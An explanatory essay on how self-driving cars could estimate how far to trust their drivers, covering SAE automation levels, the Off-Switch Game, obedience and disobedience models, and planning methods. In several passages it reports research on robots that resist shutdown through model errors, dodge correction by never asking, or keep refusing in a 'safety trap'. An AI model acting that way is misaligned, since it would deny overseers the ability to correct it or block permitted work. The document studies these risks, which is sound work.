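# How an autonomous vehicle can estimate how far to trust its user

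## What it means for a vehicle to trust its user

A self-driving vehicle still meets situations that a person might handle better, and it then needs to work out how far to rely on that person. Artificial trust is the vehicle's estimate of the probability that relying on its user in a given situation will turn out well. The user is the person whose decisions or driving the vehicle may rely on, either in the driver's seat or at a remote desk. Engineers want this estimate because a driver who is a great help to the car at one moment may endanger it twenty minutes later.

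Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway and approaches roadworks. One lane is closed, and a line of cones leads across the old lane markings towards a gap beside a parked lorry. The car detects the cones and the lorry, but its software rates the gap as almost equally likely to be a temporary lane or the entrance to the work site. The car will reach the gap in ten seconds, and the woman in the driver's seat has been reading for the last twenty minutes.

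The car has four options. It can drive on, following the more probable reading of the cones. It can ask her whether the gap is open to traffic. A question like this, asked while the vehicle keeps control, is a help request. It can hand control to her. Such a handover begins with a takeover request, a signal (a chime and a dashboard message, say) that asks the person to start driving. Or it can perform what engineers call a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the safe stop a vehicle makes when neither it nor the person can carry on driving.

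Each option depends on two estimates, one of the car's competence at this gap and one of hers. Driving on is reasonable if the car will probably get through, and is more likely to do so than she would be if the car involved her. A help request works only if she can look up, take in the layout and answer correctly within a few seconds, and if the car can then drive the path she picks. A handover demands much more of her, since she must also judge her speed and the traffic behind, and it works only if the car can keep itself safe until she has the wheel. Stopping also depends on both estimates, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is itself a hazard, worth accepting only if the car and the woman would both be likely to do worse by going on.

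Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, built a simulated car with all of these options except the question. When the car is about to leave the conditions its makers designed it for, its controller forecasts how well the automation and the driver would each do over the next few seconds. If the driver would do better, the controller issues a takeover request. If the automation would do better, the car makes an emergency stop. A real handover can also be gradual. Some designs blend the person's commands with the automation's, and control authority is the share of the final steering or braking command that comes from each.

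### Who has to respond

The estimate matters more or less depending on who is supposed to act when the automation reaches its limits. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, three of which matter here. The table is based on the definitions in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who must act at its limits | If the person does nothing |
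|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The person, with automated steering and speed control as support | The person, who must watch for trouble without waiting for an alert | Some cars brake to a halt when the driver shows no sign of supervising |
| 3 | The automation | The person, after a takeover request or an obvious vehicle fault | The car may stop in its lane; it can reach a safer spot only in some circumstances |
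| 4 | The automation | The automation | The car makes a minimal-risk manoeuvre by itself |

The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has plainer one-line descriptions. At Level 3 the car drives itself within set limits, and a person has to drive after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". At Level 4 human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk".

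For the person in the driver's seat, artificial trust matters most at Level 3. She may read, but she has to be what SAE International (2021) calls receptive, meaning able to turn her attention reliably to a signal. She doesn't have to watch the road for this, just as people can notice a telephone ringing without watching it. After the takeover request, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds, and she has to take over the driving in that time.

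The definition of Level 3 assumes that the user is qualified, able to drive and receptive. The taxonomy also defines roles by what designers expect people to do, so a driver who ignores the road still counts as the driver. A Level 3 car can therefore have someone in the right seat, with the right duties, who is unable to carry them out. Driver readiness, which these roles don't capture, is whether the person could drive safely now or within the time available.

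Lawmakers are also working on the roles of vehicle and user. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that regulators should not shift responsibility onto the user while the automation is driving, and that the role of the "fallback user" should be clear and consistent across regulations. Such rules can settle who is responsible for responding, but not whether that person is able to respond in a given situation, such as on a wet evening after an hour of reading.

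At Level 4, nobody in the car has to respond, but the vehicle may still rely on remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer queries from a driverless vehicle without steering it. In one example from SAE International, a vehicle cannot get past unannounced road construction, and a remote helper gives it a new path around the site. In another, the vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and the helper sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag. The vehicle does all the driving in both cases, so a wrong answer causes harm by affecting how the vehicle steers and brakes. Remote helpers do make mistakes, as one did about a school bus in Austin, Texas.

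### A person, a task and a moment

Natural trust is the human's trust in the vehicle, whereas artificial trust is the vehicle's trust in the human, and one can be high while the other is low. The woman with the book evidently has plenty of natural trust in her car. If anything, this is a reason for the car to be cautious about relying on her, because people who trust the automation heavily may be slow to return their attention to the road. A driver with very little natural trust can mislead the car in another way, by seizing the wheel when nothing is wrong.

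Artificial trust also differs from the person's actual trustworthiness, which is how reliable they would be. The vehicle never observes that directly. *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) describes artificial trust as a machine's belief about a person's trustworthiness for a specific task, and divides it into a belief about competence (whether the person can do the task) and one about willingness (whether they will). The paper separates a person's hidden characteristics from the visible behaviour that gives clues to them. In a car, the driver's gaze and braking are visible and give clues to their alertness and skill.

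Their model is based on earlier literature and a preliminary study in which people helped two software agents collect products in a simulated supermarket, so applying it to driving is an extrapolation. The division is still useful, because a driver who wants to get back to her book may tap "yes" on a help request without looking up, and that answer is unreliable however well she drives.

Because competence and readiness vary separately, one general score for a driver will not do. A skilled driver may be asleep, and an alert one may never have driven on ice. The estimate has to take the form of a conditional probability:

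artificial trust = P(good outcome | the vehicle relies on this user for this task, in these conditions, at this moment)

For a handover, a rough estimate of trust multiplies the probability that the person responds in time by the probability that they then drive well enough. In an invented example, an experienced driver absorbed in a book has a 0.70 probability of responding in time and a 0.98 probability of then handling the roadworks well. For a watchful beginner, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.70. Both products are about 0.69, but the car should treat the two people differently, because an earlier takeover request would help the experienced driver a great deal and the beginner hardly at all. Even a correct product can therefore leave out information the vehicle needs to choose what to do.

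Checking such numbers is hard. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023), in *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork*, call the lack of ground truth for human trustworthiness their main challenge. They compared their measures with people's opinions of their own trustworthiness, and concluded that those opinions can be far from reality. They instead judge the decisions that follow from the estimate, comparing them with those of a machine that always trusts people, one that never does, and one that chooses at random.

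Performance is easier to measure in driving than in most teamwork, because a car can detect whether it left its lane or came close to hitting something. This advantage is limited, though, because if the car stops at roadworks, nobody finds out how its user would have driven through them. A vehicle that starts with a low estimate of how far to trust its user can therefore keep that estimate by never giving her a chance to prove it wrong.

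### Known and unknown conditions

The car's estimate of itself can also be wrong, most easily in places the car has no experience of. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and traffic the automation was designed for, such as motorways in fair weather with clear lane markings. Conditions are known if they lie inside this domain and resemble what the vehicle has encountered before, and unknown otherwise.

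Both halves of the test are necessary. The driverless vehicle in SAE International's construction example was inside its operational design domain when it got stuck. The edge of the domain can also be unclear. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway system that requires visible lane lines and meets a short stretch where they have faded. It keeps driving by relying on its map and the vehicle in front. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the system issues a takeover request. The automation determines when conditions have changed enough to require a request, so a perception error can cause it to misjudge whether it needs help.

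Some unknown conditions are easy to flag. Ríos Insua and colleagues have their car forecast its surroundings and warn the driver when it observes something that the forecast rated very improbable, such as a sudden obstacle. Conditions that the vehicle wrongly classifies as familiar are harder to flag. For example, the contractor might paint temporary yellow lines over the old white ones, and the software might pick out the white lines with high confidence. Nothing would look improbable, so the car would not request help and would drive towards the closed lane.

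Such mistakes also damage the vehicle's estimate of the user. If the woman looks up, sees the yellow lines and turns the wheel sharply, the car will record that she steered out of a clearly marked lane for no apparent reason. If the car lowers its trust in people who disagree with it, it will trust her less just when she has been most useful.

### What the vehicle can observe

One of the two main sources of evidence about the user is the handover response, which includes whether the person reacts to a takeover request, how soon, and what they do with the controls. Speed alone is a poor guide, because someone who grabs the wheel within a second may then swerve. Takeover quality measures how well the person drives just after a handover. Ríos Insua and colleagues score this driving against their model's prediction for the driver and use the result in later decisions.

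The other source is the vehicle's stability after it has followed a human decision. If the car takes the gap on the woman's advice and then has to brake hard or lurches back across the cones, her answer was probably a bad one. This works for both help requests and handovers, and it doesn't need a camera pointed at her face. But it is indirect, because a good decision can make the car unsteady, such as braking hard for a child in the road, and a wrong turn on an empty road can be smooth.

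Most researchers have studied people's trust in machines, not machines' trust in people. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla, 2020) observed that work on the subject had mostly taken this approach and neglected the mutual character of trust. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) still describes the machine's side as the less explored one. Annika Larsson, a researcher at the safety-technology supplier Veoneer, described a similar imbalance in cars. She said in Axios' *Building trust in automated vehicles is a two-way street* (2019) that "the onus is on the driver to understand the car", with no matching onus on the car to understand the driver. Veoneer was then demonstrating a car that tracked the driver's facial expressions and eye movements to work out when to step in.

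Existing work on the vehicle's side varies widely in kind. Theorists have asked when a machine should follow a human who makes mistakes, and modellers have turned similar reasoning into planning rules and statistical estimates and tested some of them on simulated cars. Experiments with drivers show how real people respond to takeover requests, though usually in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. A few groups have built prototypes that compare the driver's fitness to drive with the automation's. Driverless cars on public roads, with remote helpers answering their queries, provide the most realistic but least controlled evidence.

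## Theoretical models of when a machine should follow an imperfect human

A car that asks its user a question still has to decide how far to trust her answer. Theorists have studied this decision through small games between a human and a robot, in which the robot tries to do what is best for the human but either of them may choose badly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the best known of these games in *The Off-Switch Game*, to study when a robot that could disable its own off switch would do better to leave it working. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game describes any machine that can pass a decision to a human, so it also fits a car that could ask its user whether to drive through a gap in a line of cones.

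### Acting, stopping or deferring

The game has one robot, one human and one action the robot might take. The action's value to the human, U, is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it, represented as a probability distribution.

The robot moves first. It can act at once, which is worth U to the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting. The human then either lets the robot act, yielding U, or switches it off, yielding 0.

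Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The gain from deferring is then

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected value when the human chooses. The second is the highest expected value the robot can achieve alone, by acting if the expected value of U is positive and stopping otherwise. Deferring has the higher expected value when Δ is above zero.

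A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. Because she blocks the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both kinds of outcome possible. Even a very confident robot therefore loses nothing by waiting for her. This result holds because her choice depends on U. If she tossed a coin instead, deferring would produce a mixture of acting and stopping, which cannot beat the better of the two.

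Real people fall somewhere between these extremes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car may well have a fault, but a toddler could hardly recognise it, so offering the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. To cover such cases they use a noisily rational human, who usually chooses well but makes mistakes, most often when little is at stake:

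π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows towards infinity her choice approaches a coin toss. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring splits into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and a correction is any choice by the human that goes against the robot's best guess. The second part is the loss that corrections would cause if they happened at random. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is uncertain than when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

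Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct, but a robot built to be always very unsure would be of little use.

### How reliable the user has to be

This example of the trade-off is invented and not taken from any of these papers. Suppose driving into the gap is worth +10 if it is a temporary lane and −20 if it leads into the work site, while stopping is worth 0. If the car assigns a probability of 0.7 to the temporary lane, driving on is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average.

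Suppose the car asks a user who refuses a good plan or approves a bad one with probability e. Deferring to her is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. This is more than 1, and so makes asking her worthwhile, as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46.

| Car's probability that the plan is good | Best it can do alone | Value of deferring | Deferring pays while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 (stop) | 5 − 15e | 0.33 |
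| 0.70 | 1 (drive on) | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 (drive on) | 9.5 − 10.5e | 0.095 |

If the car puts the probability that its own choice is right at 0.95, it should not follow a user who is wrong one time in ten. The surer the car is, the more reliable the user has to be. The highest error rate at which the car should still follow her is never above one half, and it reaches one half only when the car is indifferent between driving on and stopping.

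Wängberg and colleagues give the human separate error rates for good and bad actions, a distinction that matters in a car and that a single error rate hides. A nervous user might catch every bad plan but refuse half of the good ones, while a complacent user might approve every good plan but miss half of the bad ones. When the car's probability that its plan is good is 0.7, both are worth asking, with values of 3.5 and 4 against 1 for driving on without asking. At 0.95 the complacent user is still worth asking (9 against 8.5), but asking the nervous one lowers the value to 4.75. A user who taps "yes" without looking adds nothing in either case, because deferring to her is the same as driving on.

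If the user is instead noisily rational with β = 10, she approves the good plan 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. When the car puts the probability that its plan is good at 0.7, deferring to her is worth 4.4, so the car should ask. At 0.95, deferring is worth 6.8, less than the 8.5 from driving on. In this model, people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. That fits a driver who is paying attention and weighing up the options, but one who is looking at a book can miss a lorry as easily as a cone.

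In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a robot that learns a human's preferences from her choices. The human chooses almost at random between options of similar value, as a person might under time pressure. They again found that the robot has reason to leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

Asking the user a question also causes delay and distraction. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines how far the original result depends on assuming that asking has no downside, that the human is rational and that the game is played only once. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the Off-Switch Game, and corrigibility is a machine's readiness to accept correction.) In the roadworks example, if the delay and distraction count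 as a loss of 2, the threshold falls from 0.46 to 0.31. For the car that is 95% sure, a loss of 1 is enough to make asking pointless, even if the user is never wrong.

Freedman and Gleave also found a problem with games of many rounds in which the human can only approve an action or order a shutdown. A robot with other useful actions to try will ignore the shutdown order and propose something else. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this, because the human can then reject one plan without ending the game. A driver at the roadworks likewise needs to be able to reject a gap without telling the car to stop.

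### When the car and the user see different things

In the Off-Switch Game, the human knows the value of the action, but the woman at the roadworks does not know for certain that the gap is open. She may be able to read a hand-painted sign that the car's software cannot, while the car's radar detects a van approaching from behind.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an assistant who each have only part of the relevant information. In its main example, the assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the system is worth +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, and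 old code fails harmlessly on the new one, for a payoff of −1.

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the human's policy stays the same, but the average rises to 1.75. So a machine can be right not to ask even when the human reasons perfectly, because what the machine knows can let it decide some cases better.

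Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information, or the machine less, can counterintuitively make it best for the machine to defer less often. An engineer who adds a display that shows drivers more of what the car sees should therefore reconsider when the car ought to ask the driver.

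A request can itself also give the human information. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator cannot see. As far as she knows, the robot's planned grasp has a 30% chance of being dangerous, with a value of −840, and a 70% chance of being safe, with a value of +430. Her expected value is +49, so she would let it go ahead. The robot predicts this and doesn't ask, because asking carries a penalty of 100, and the stack will probably topple.

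The operator would stop the grasp if she understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. She decides poorly because she misunderstands the request, but a car could easily record a similar decision as a lack of skill. If a car uses the same chime for routine and urgent questions, its users may approve the urgent ones without checking, and its estimate of their reliability will then partly reflect the design of its interface.

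### Obedience and its price

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two driving cases. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

In Milli and colleagues' model, the human orders an action at each step, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. The human's preferences are a set of weights on features of each action, which for a car might include speed, comfort and distance from the cones. The robot doesn't know the weights and infers them from her orders. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns on average compared with following every order.

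A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person in charge, so its advantage over her is zero. If she is perfectly rational, no robot can improve on that. If she makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model can do better by inferring what she wants from her past orders and disobeying those that don't serve it. In simulations, the robot obeys less over time, until it follows only the orders that are actually best. Less rational humans leave more room for improvement, but their orders are noisier evidence of what they want, so the robot takes longer to learn from them.

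These gains depend on the robot's list of features. When Milli and colleagues gave the robot irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more often than it should have but still ended up with the full advantage. When they left out features that mattered to the human, the robot obeyed too little, and its advantage could become negative, meaning it would have done better to follow every order. For example, a car with no feature for ice on the road would treat an order to slow down as a mistake.

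A robot can sometimes detect that its model is missing features. Milli and colleagues use a robot that picks the weights under which the human's orders would have been most probable. This robot nearly always obeys the first order, because some set of weights usually makes that order the best choice. If it would disobey the first order, its model probably can't account for what the human wants.

They turned this into a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders, but it also fits its model to each order separately and checks whether the model would have chosen the same action. If the model and the orders disagree too often, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise. Obeying ten orders from a stranger is riskier on a road, but a car could run a similar check while a person drives it manually.

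### Disobedience and the safety trap

Guide dogs learn to disobey in a more limited way, by refusing a command to step into the road when a car is coming. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that machines should have a similar ability, and describes five steps that should come before a machine overrides a command. The machine needs a standing goal, such as keeping the person safe, and has to understand the immediate command. It then infers the plan behind the command and checks whether that plan conflicts with either goal. If it does, the machine tries to resolve the conflict by suggesting another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, refusing. Mirsky also describes the reverse of a handover, in which a machine takes control back from a person for a limited time.

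*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation mathematically. A leader (the handler) proposes an action, and a follower (the dog) either obeys or disobeys. Disobeying changes nothing. Each action reaches the goal, harms the leader or does neither. The leader can recognise actions that reach the goal but cannot tell harmful actions from those that do neither, whereas the follower can tell all three apart. The leader receives +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being harmed. The follower receives +1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one.

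With these rewards the follower gains nothing from reaching the goal, which can leave the players in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. This is a set of situations in which no available action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. The leader keeps proposing actions, the follower keeps blocking the harmful ones and collecting its reward, and they never reach the goal. Hornig and Mirsky show that two players who choose perfectly avoid the trap whenever the goal is reachable from the start, because the leader can keep insisting on actions that lead towards it.

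Their proof assumes a world that doesn't change and a follower that never makes mistakes, and they name both as limits. A motorway breaks the first assumption. While the car rejects one route after another through the roadworks, it is either running out of road or standing in a live lane with traffic approaching from behind. A refusal can never harm the leader in the game, but it can be the most dangerous choice on a road. An engineer who rewarded a car only for blocking bad commands would risk building one that refuses even when refusing is more dangerous. Mirsky's fifth step offers a way to avoid this, because a car that proposes another route can refuse a command and still make progress.

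### When the car's own model is wrong

A car that scores its user may overrule her when she is right, because its own model of the world is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. A risky action is worth either +2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The robot has a 10% chance of having a programming error that makes it treat the −50 as +54. A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the pair can gain in all the other games. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot is free to decide whether to obey it, since the faulty robot calculates that it shouldn't.

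In the roadworks example, the same thing could happen with a milder error. Suppose the car puts the probability that the gap is open at 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.7, and its user errs 20% of the time. The car calculates that asking her is worth 7.4 and driving on is worth 8.5, so it drives on. With the correct probability of 0.7, asking is worth 4.4 and driving on is worth 1.

The error also distorts the car's estimate of her, as happened with the temporary yellow lines. If she objects to the plan, the car will calculate an 83% chance that she is mistaken, when the correct figure is 37%.

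One reply is to hard-wire the robot's response to a shutdown order, so that the faulty model doesn't make the decision. In Carey's example, such a robot earns 0.9 on average, because the human can steer a working robot to the safe action and switch off a broken one. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify even if the rest of the software is full of errors. This approach fails if the robot can avoid situations where the human can press the switch. A car that never resists being overruled could still do this by never sending a help request.

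A hard-wired override cannot cover every command from everyone, because a child might press the wrong button. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) takes the middle position that people should have the last word in at least some situations, because machines are sometimes wrong too.

A second reply is that the machine should rely less on its own model when a person does something the model cannot explain. The test with ten orders is one way to do this, but Carey shows how it can fail when a robot's software treats two different actions, one better than the other, as the same action. The robot predicts the human's choices perfectly and passes the test, then keeps picking the worse action. A car that cannot tell temporary yellow lines from old white ones could likewise pass the test on every road without roadworks.

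Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tried a more continuous version on a real robot arm. The robot estimates both what the person wants and how well any of its explanations fits what she is doing. They also call this second estimate β, but here a high value means a good fit. When β is low, the robot learns little from her input.

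Twelve people guided the robot's arm as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, a goal included in the robot's model, the robot had high confidence in the right explanation for ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the model did not account for, the robot had low confidence in every explanation. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident in the wrong explanation.

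For a car, interpreting a low value is the harder problem. In the Off-Switch Game, an erratic pattern of choices is a sign of an unreliable human, while Bobu and colleagues read a similar pattern as a sign of an incomplete model. The user's inputs alone cannot settle which reading is right, so a car would need other evidence, such as what it found beyond the cones or whether other drivers steered the same way at the same place.

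Public opinion also gives manufacturers a reason to be careful about overruling people. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the first study, a machine that wrongly overruled a driver who was on a safe course scored about 82 for blame and responsibility, and the driver scored about 20. A machine that failed to correct a driver's mistake scored about 53. These ratings measure blame, not safety, so a manufacturer guided by them could build a car that defers too readily.

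### A known error rate and a simple veto

Most of these calculations assume that the human's reliability is known. Benavoli and colleagues, for example, state that both players know how noisy the human's choices are. Milli and colleagues found a partial exception, in which the robot chooses the same actions even if it is wrong about how rational the human is. But this result applies once the human has given an order, so it doesn't help a car decide whether to ask her.

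Deciding whether to follow the user can require a lot of evidence. The car that is 95% sure needs a user who errs less than 9.5% of the time. To establish this with 95% confidence from her answers alone, it would need about thirty correct answers in a row, all given in comparable conditions. Learning error rates from sparser data is a separate statistical problem.

The human in these games also has an easy job, because she only approves, refuses or orders an action and the machine carries it out. Her role is much closer to answering a help request, or remotely choosing a path for a driverless car, than to a handover, in which the person has to judge the situation and then drive through it. Her error rate on questions is weak evidence of whether she can steer around the cones ten seconds after putting down her book.

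In the Off-Switch Game, a refusal is also safe and has a value of exactly 0. If refusing the gap means a hurried stop in a motorway lane, with a value of, say, −5, the threshold in the 0.7 case falls from 0.46 to 0.30. A car choosing whether to ask the user, hand over control or stop therefore needs a separate value for each option, and the value of handing over depends on how well the user drives.

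## Planning models for driving on, asking, handing over or stopping

A car choosing between driving on, asking, handing over and stopping has to compare these options on one scale and account for how each affects what it can do next. Engineers use planning models to calculate the course of action with the lowest expected cost. The simplest model covers a single choice.

### Four options on one scale

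The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Each option at the roadworks has an expected loss, which combines the risk of a crash with delay and inconvenience. Driving on costs 2 and stopping costs 1. Handing over costs 0.2 if the woman in the driver's seat is ready to drive and 5 if she isn't. If r is the probability that she is ready, the expected loss from a handover is

0.2r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4.8r

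This is less than the cost of stopping only when r is above about 0.83, so the car should stop even if she would be ready four times out of five.

Asking carries a penalty of 0.4 + 5.9e, where e is the probability that the helper answers wrongly. The 0.4 covers delay and distraction, which occur even when the answer is right. Asking is better than stopping only when e is below about 0.10. The helper may be the woman or someone at a remote desk, so r and e can describe different people.

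| Readiness r | Error rate e | Hand over | Ask | Stop | Drive on | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 | Hand over |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1 | 2 | Stop |

These thresholds depend on the road as well as the person. On a blind bend at night, stopping might carry a penalty of 3, so the car's best option alone would be to drive on, with a penalty of 2. Handing over would then make sense if r were above about 0.63, and asking would make sense if e were below about 0.27. The car could therefore be right to rely on her at the bend but wrong to 500 metres later, even if nothing about her has changed.

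### Planning with a hidden state

A single comparison leaves out the order of events. For example, the car could ask first and stop if no answer comes, but after stopping in a live lane it may struggle to get moving again. The standard model for a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations the car could be in), actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the cost of each step. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. Solving the model produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state to minimize the expected total cost.

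A Markov decision process assumes that the car always knows which state it is in. The car can measure its speed and its distance from the cones, but it cannot directly measure whether the woman is ready. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, treats her readiness as a hidden state. The car's belief about that state is a probability, which it revises after each observation.

Suppose the car in the invented example starts with a probability of 0.5 that she is ready. Its camera detects her eyes on the road in 80% of checks when she is ready and in 20% when she isn't. One check that finds her eyes on the road raises the probability to 0.8, which is too low for a handover. A second raises it to 0.94, and the expected loss from a handover falls to 0.48, about half the loss from stopping.

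Waiting for another look can therefore reduce the expected loss. After the first glance, the next check has a 68% chance of finding her eyes on the road, in which case the car hands over at a loss of 0.48. Otherwise the probability that she is ready drops back to 0.5, and the car stops at a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.65, so waiting is better than stopping at once if the delay adds less than 0.35. A POMDP policy takes such gains into account, while a rule that compares the four options only once would make the car stop. A real car would gain less from waiting, because two glances a fraction of a second apart are hardly independent evidence.

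A POMDP can also treat the driver as the decision-maker. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) models a person who has just taken over, gets partial and noisy observations of the road, and earns a reward for moving forward and staying near the centre of the lane. A car could use a model like this to predict takeover quality, and so assign a penalty to a handover before offering one.

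### Learning where the machine needs help

The example so far assumes the costs are known, but a new car has to learn where it needs a person. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a competence-aware system, which learns this from how people respond to it. For every situation, the system plans both an action and one of four levels of human involvement, which differ from SAE International's levels.

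| Level | What the person does | Feedback the system can receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Carries out the action manually | None in this model |
| 1, verified | Approves or rejects the action beforehand | Approval or disapproval |
| 2, supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or nothing |
| 3, unsupervised | Nothing | None |

For a car, level 1 means asking for help and level 0 means handing over control. The system has an autonomy profile, which lists the levels it may use for each action in each situation, and a feedback profile, which estimates how likely the person is to give each response. If the feedback profile predicts approval 90% of the time, the planner assigns a 90% chance to an approved action and a 10% chance to a wasted request. It adds a penalty for the person's effort and picks the plan with the lowest expected total penalty. Asking gains little if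 the answer is almost certain to be yes, and manual control may be better if the answer is usually no.

The system cannot learn how people respond at a level of autonomy it has never used, but trying new levels at random would be dangerous. So Basich and colleagues use gated exploration, in which the system needs a person's permission before it tries a level outside its autonomy profile. They recommend starting with a strict profile where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and a looser one for motorway driving.

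They prove that such a system eventually settles on the lowest-cost level for every action in every situation. The proof requires that the person almost always answers the same question in the same way, that the probabilities of their responses stabilize, and that every situation keeps recurring. There must also be a route from the starting level to the best one through levels the person is willing to allow.

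The best level in this proof depends on the person as well as the machine. Basich and colleagues point out that someone who underestimates the system can hold it at a lower level than its competence justifies. A user can also let it rise too high. If a supervisor dozes at level 2, she never overrides anything, and the feedback profile will look the same as if the machine needed no supervision. The system must still ask her before it moves to level 3, but a user who taps "yes" without looking would approve the move.

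Basich and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a delivery robot crossed a campus with busy crossings and coloured doors, and had to learn from feedback which doors it could open in each building. On its first trip along a fixed route, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions and acted unsupervised for 41.7%. By trip 150, it acted unsupervised for 87.5% and left the rest to a person. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to reach the best level in nearly all the situations it could still encounter, or about 375 when the start and destination varied.

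In the driving simulation, the car has to pull into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle blocking its own. Another vehicle may then fill the space behind it and prevent it from reversing. Before pulling out, the car can either ask for approval or leave the driving to a person. Once it is in the oncoming lane, waiting for an answer is no longer safe, and its starting profile allows only manual driving or supervised action. With fewer than 60 pieces of feedback, most of them from the first 20 runs, the car reached the best level in almost 90% of situations, and it eventually passed the obstacle without supervision.

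These results concern how quickly a machine can learn from a consistent person. The simulations involved no human drivers, and the model leaves out the process of transferring control. It also treats the person's feedback as the standard to learn from and does not separately estimate how often she is wrong. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, and cannot tell the two apart, so correct feedback will seem random to it. A car could misjudge its user in the same way.

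### Forecasting when to request a takeover

For a handover, the car also has to decide when to send the takeover request. Ríos Insua and colleagues designed a controller that looks a few seconds ahead, for instance in ten steps of half a second. They advise making this horizon at least as long as the driver's reaction time plus a safety margin.

At each step the controller forecasts whether the car will stay inside its operational design domain, what the surrounding traffic and pedestrians will do, and what state the driver will be in. The controller can't directly observe the driver's state, which might be "aware", "sleepy" or "distracted". It projects its last estimate of that state forward, allowing for events on the road that could affect the driver, such as a sudden obstacle. It then corrects the projection with new readings, such as head position and blinks. This resembles the two-glance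 calculation, except that the driver's state can change between readings.

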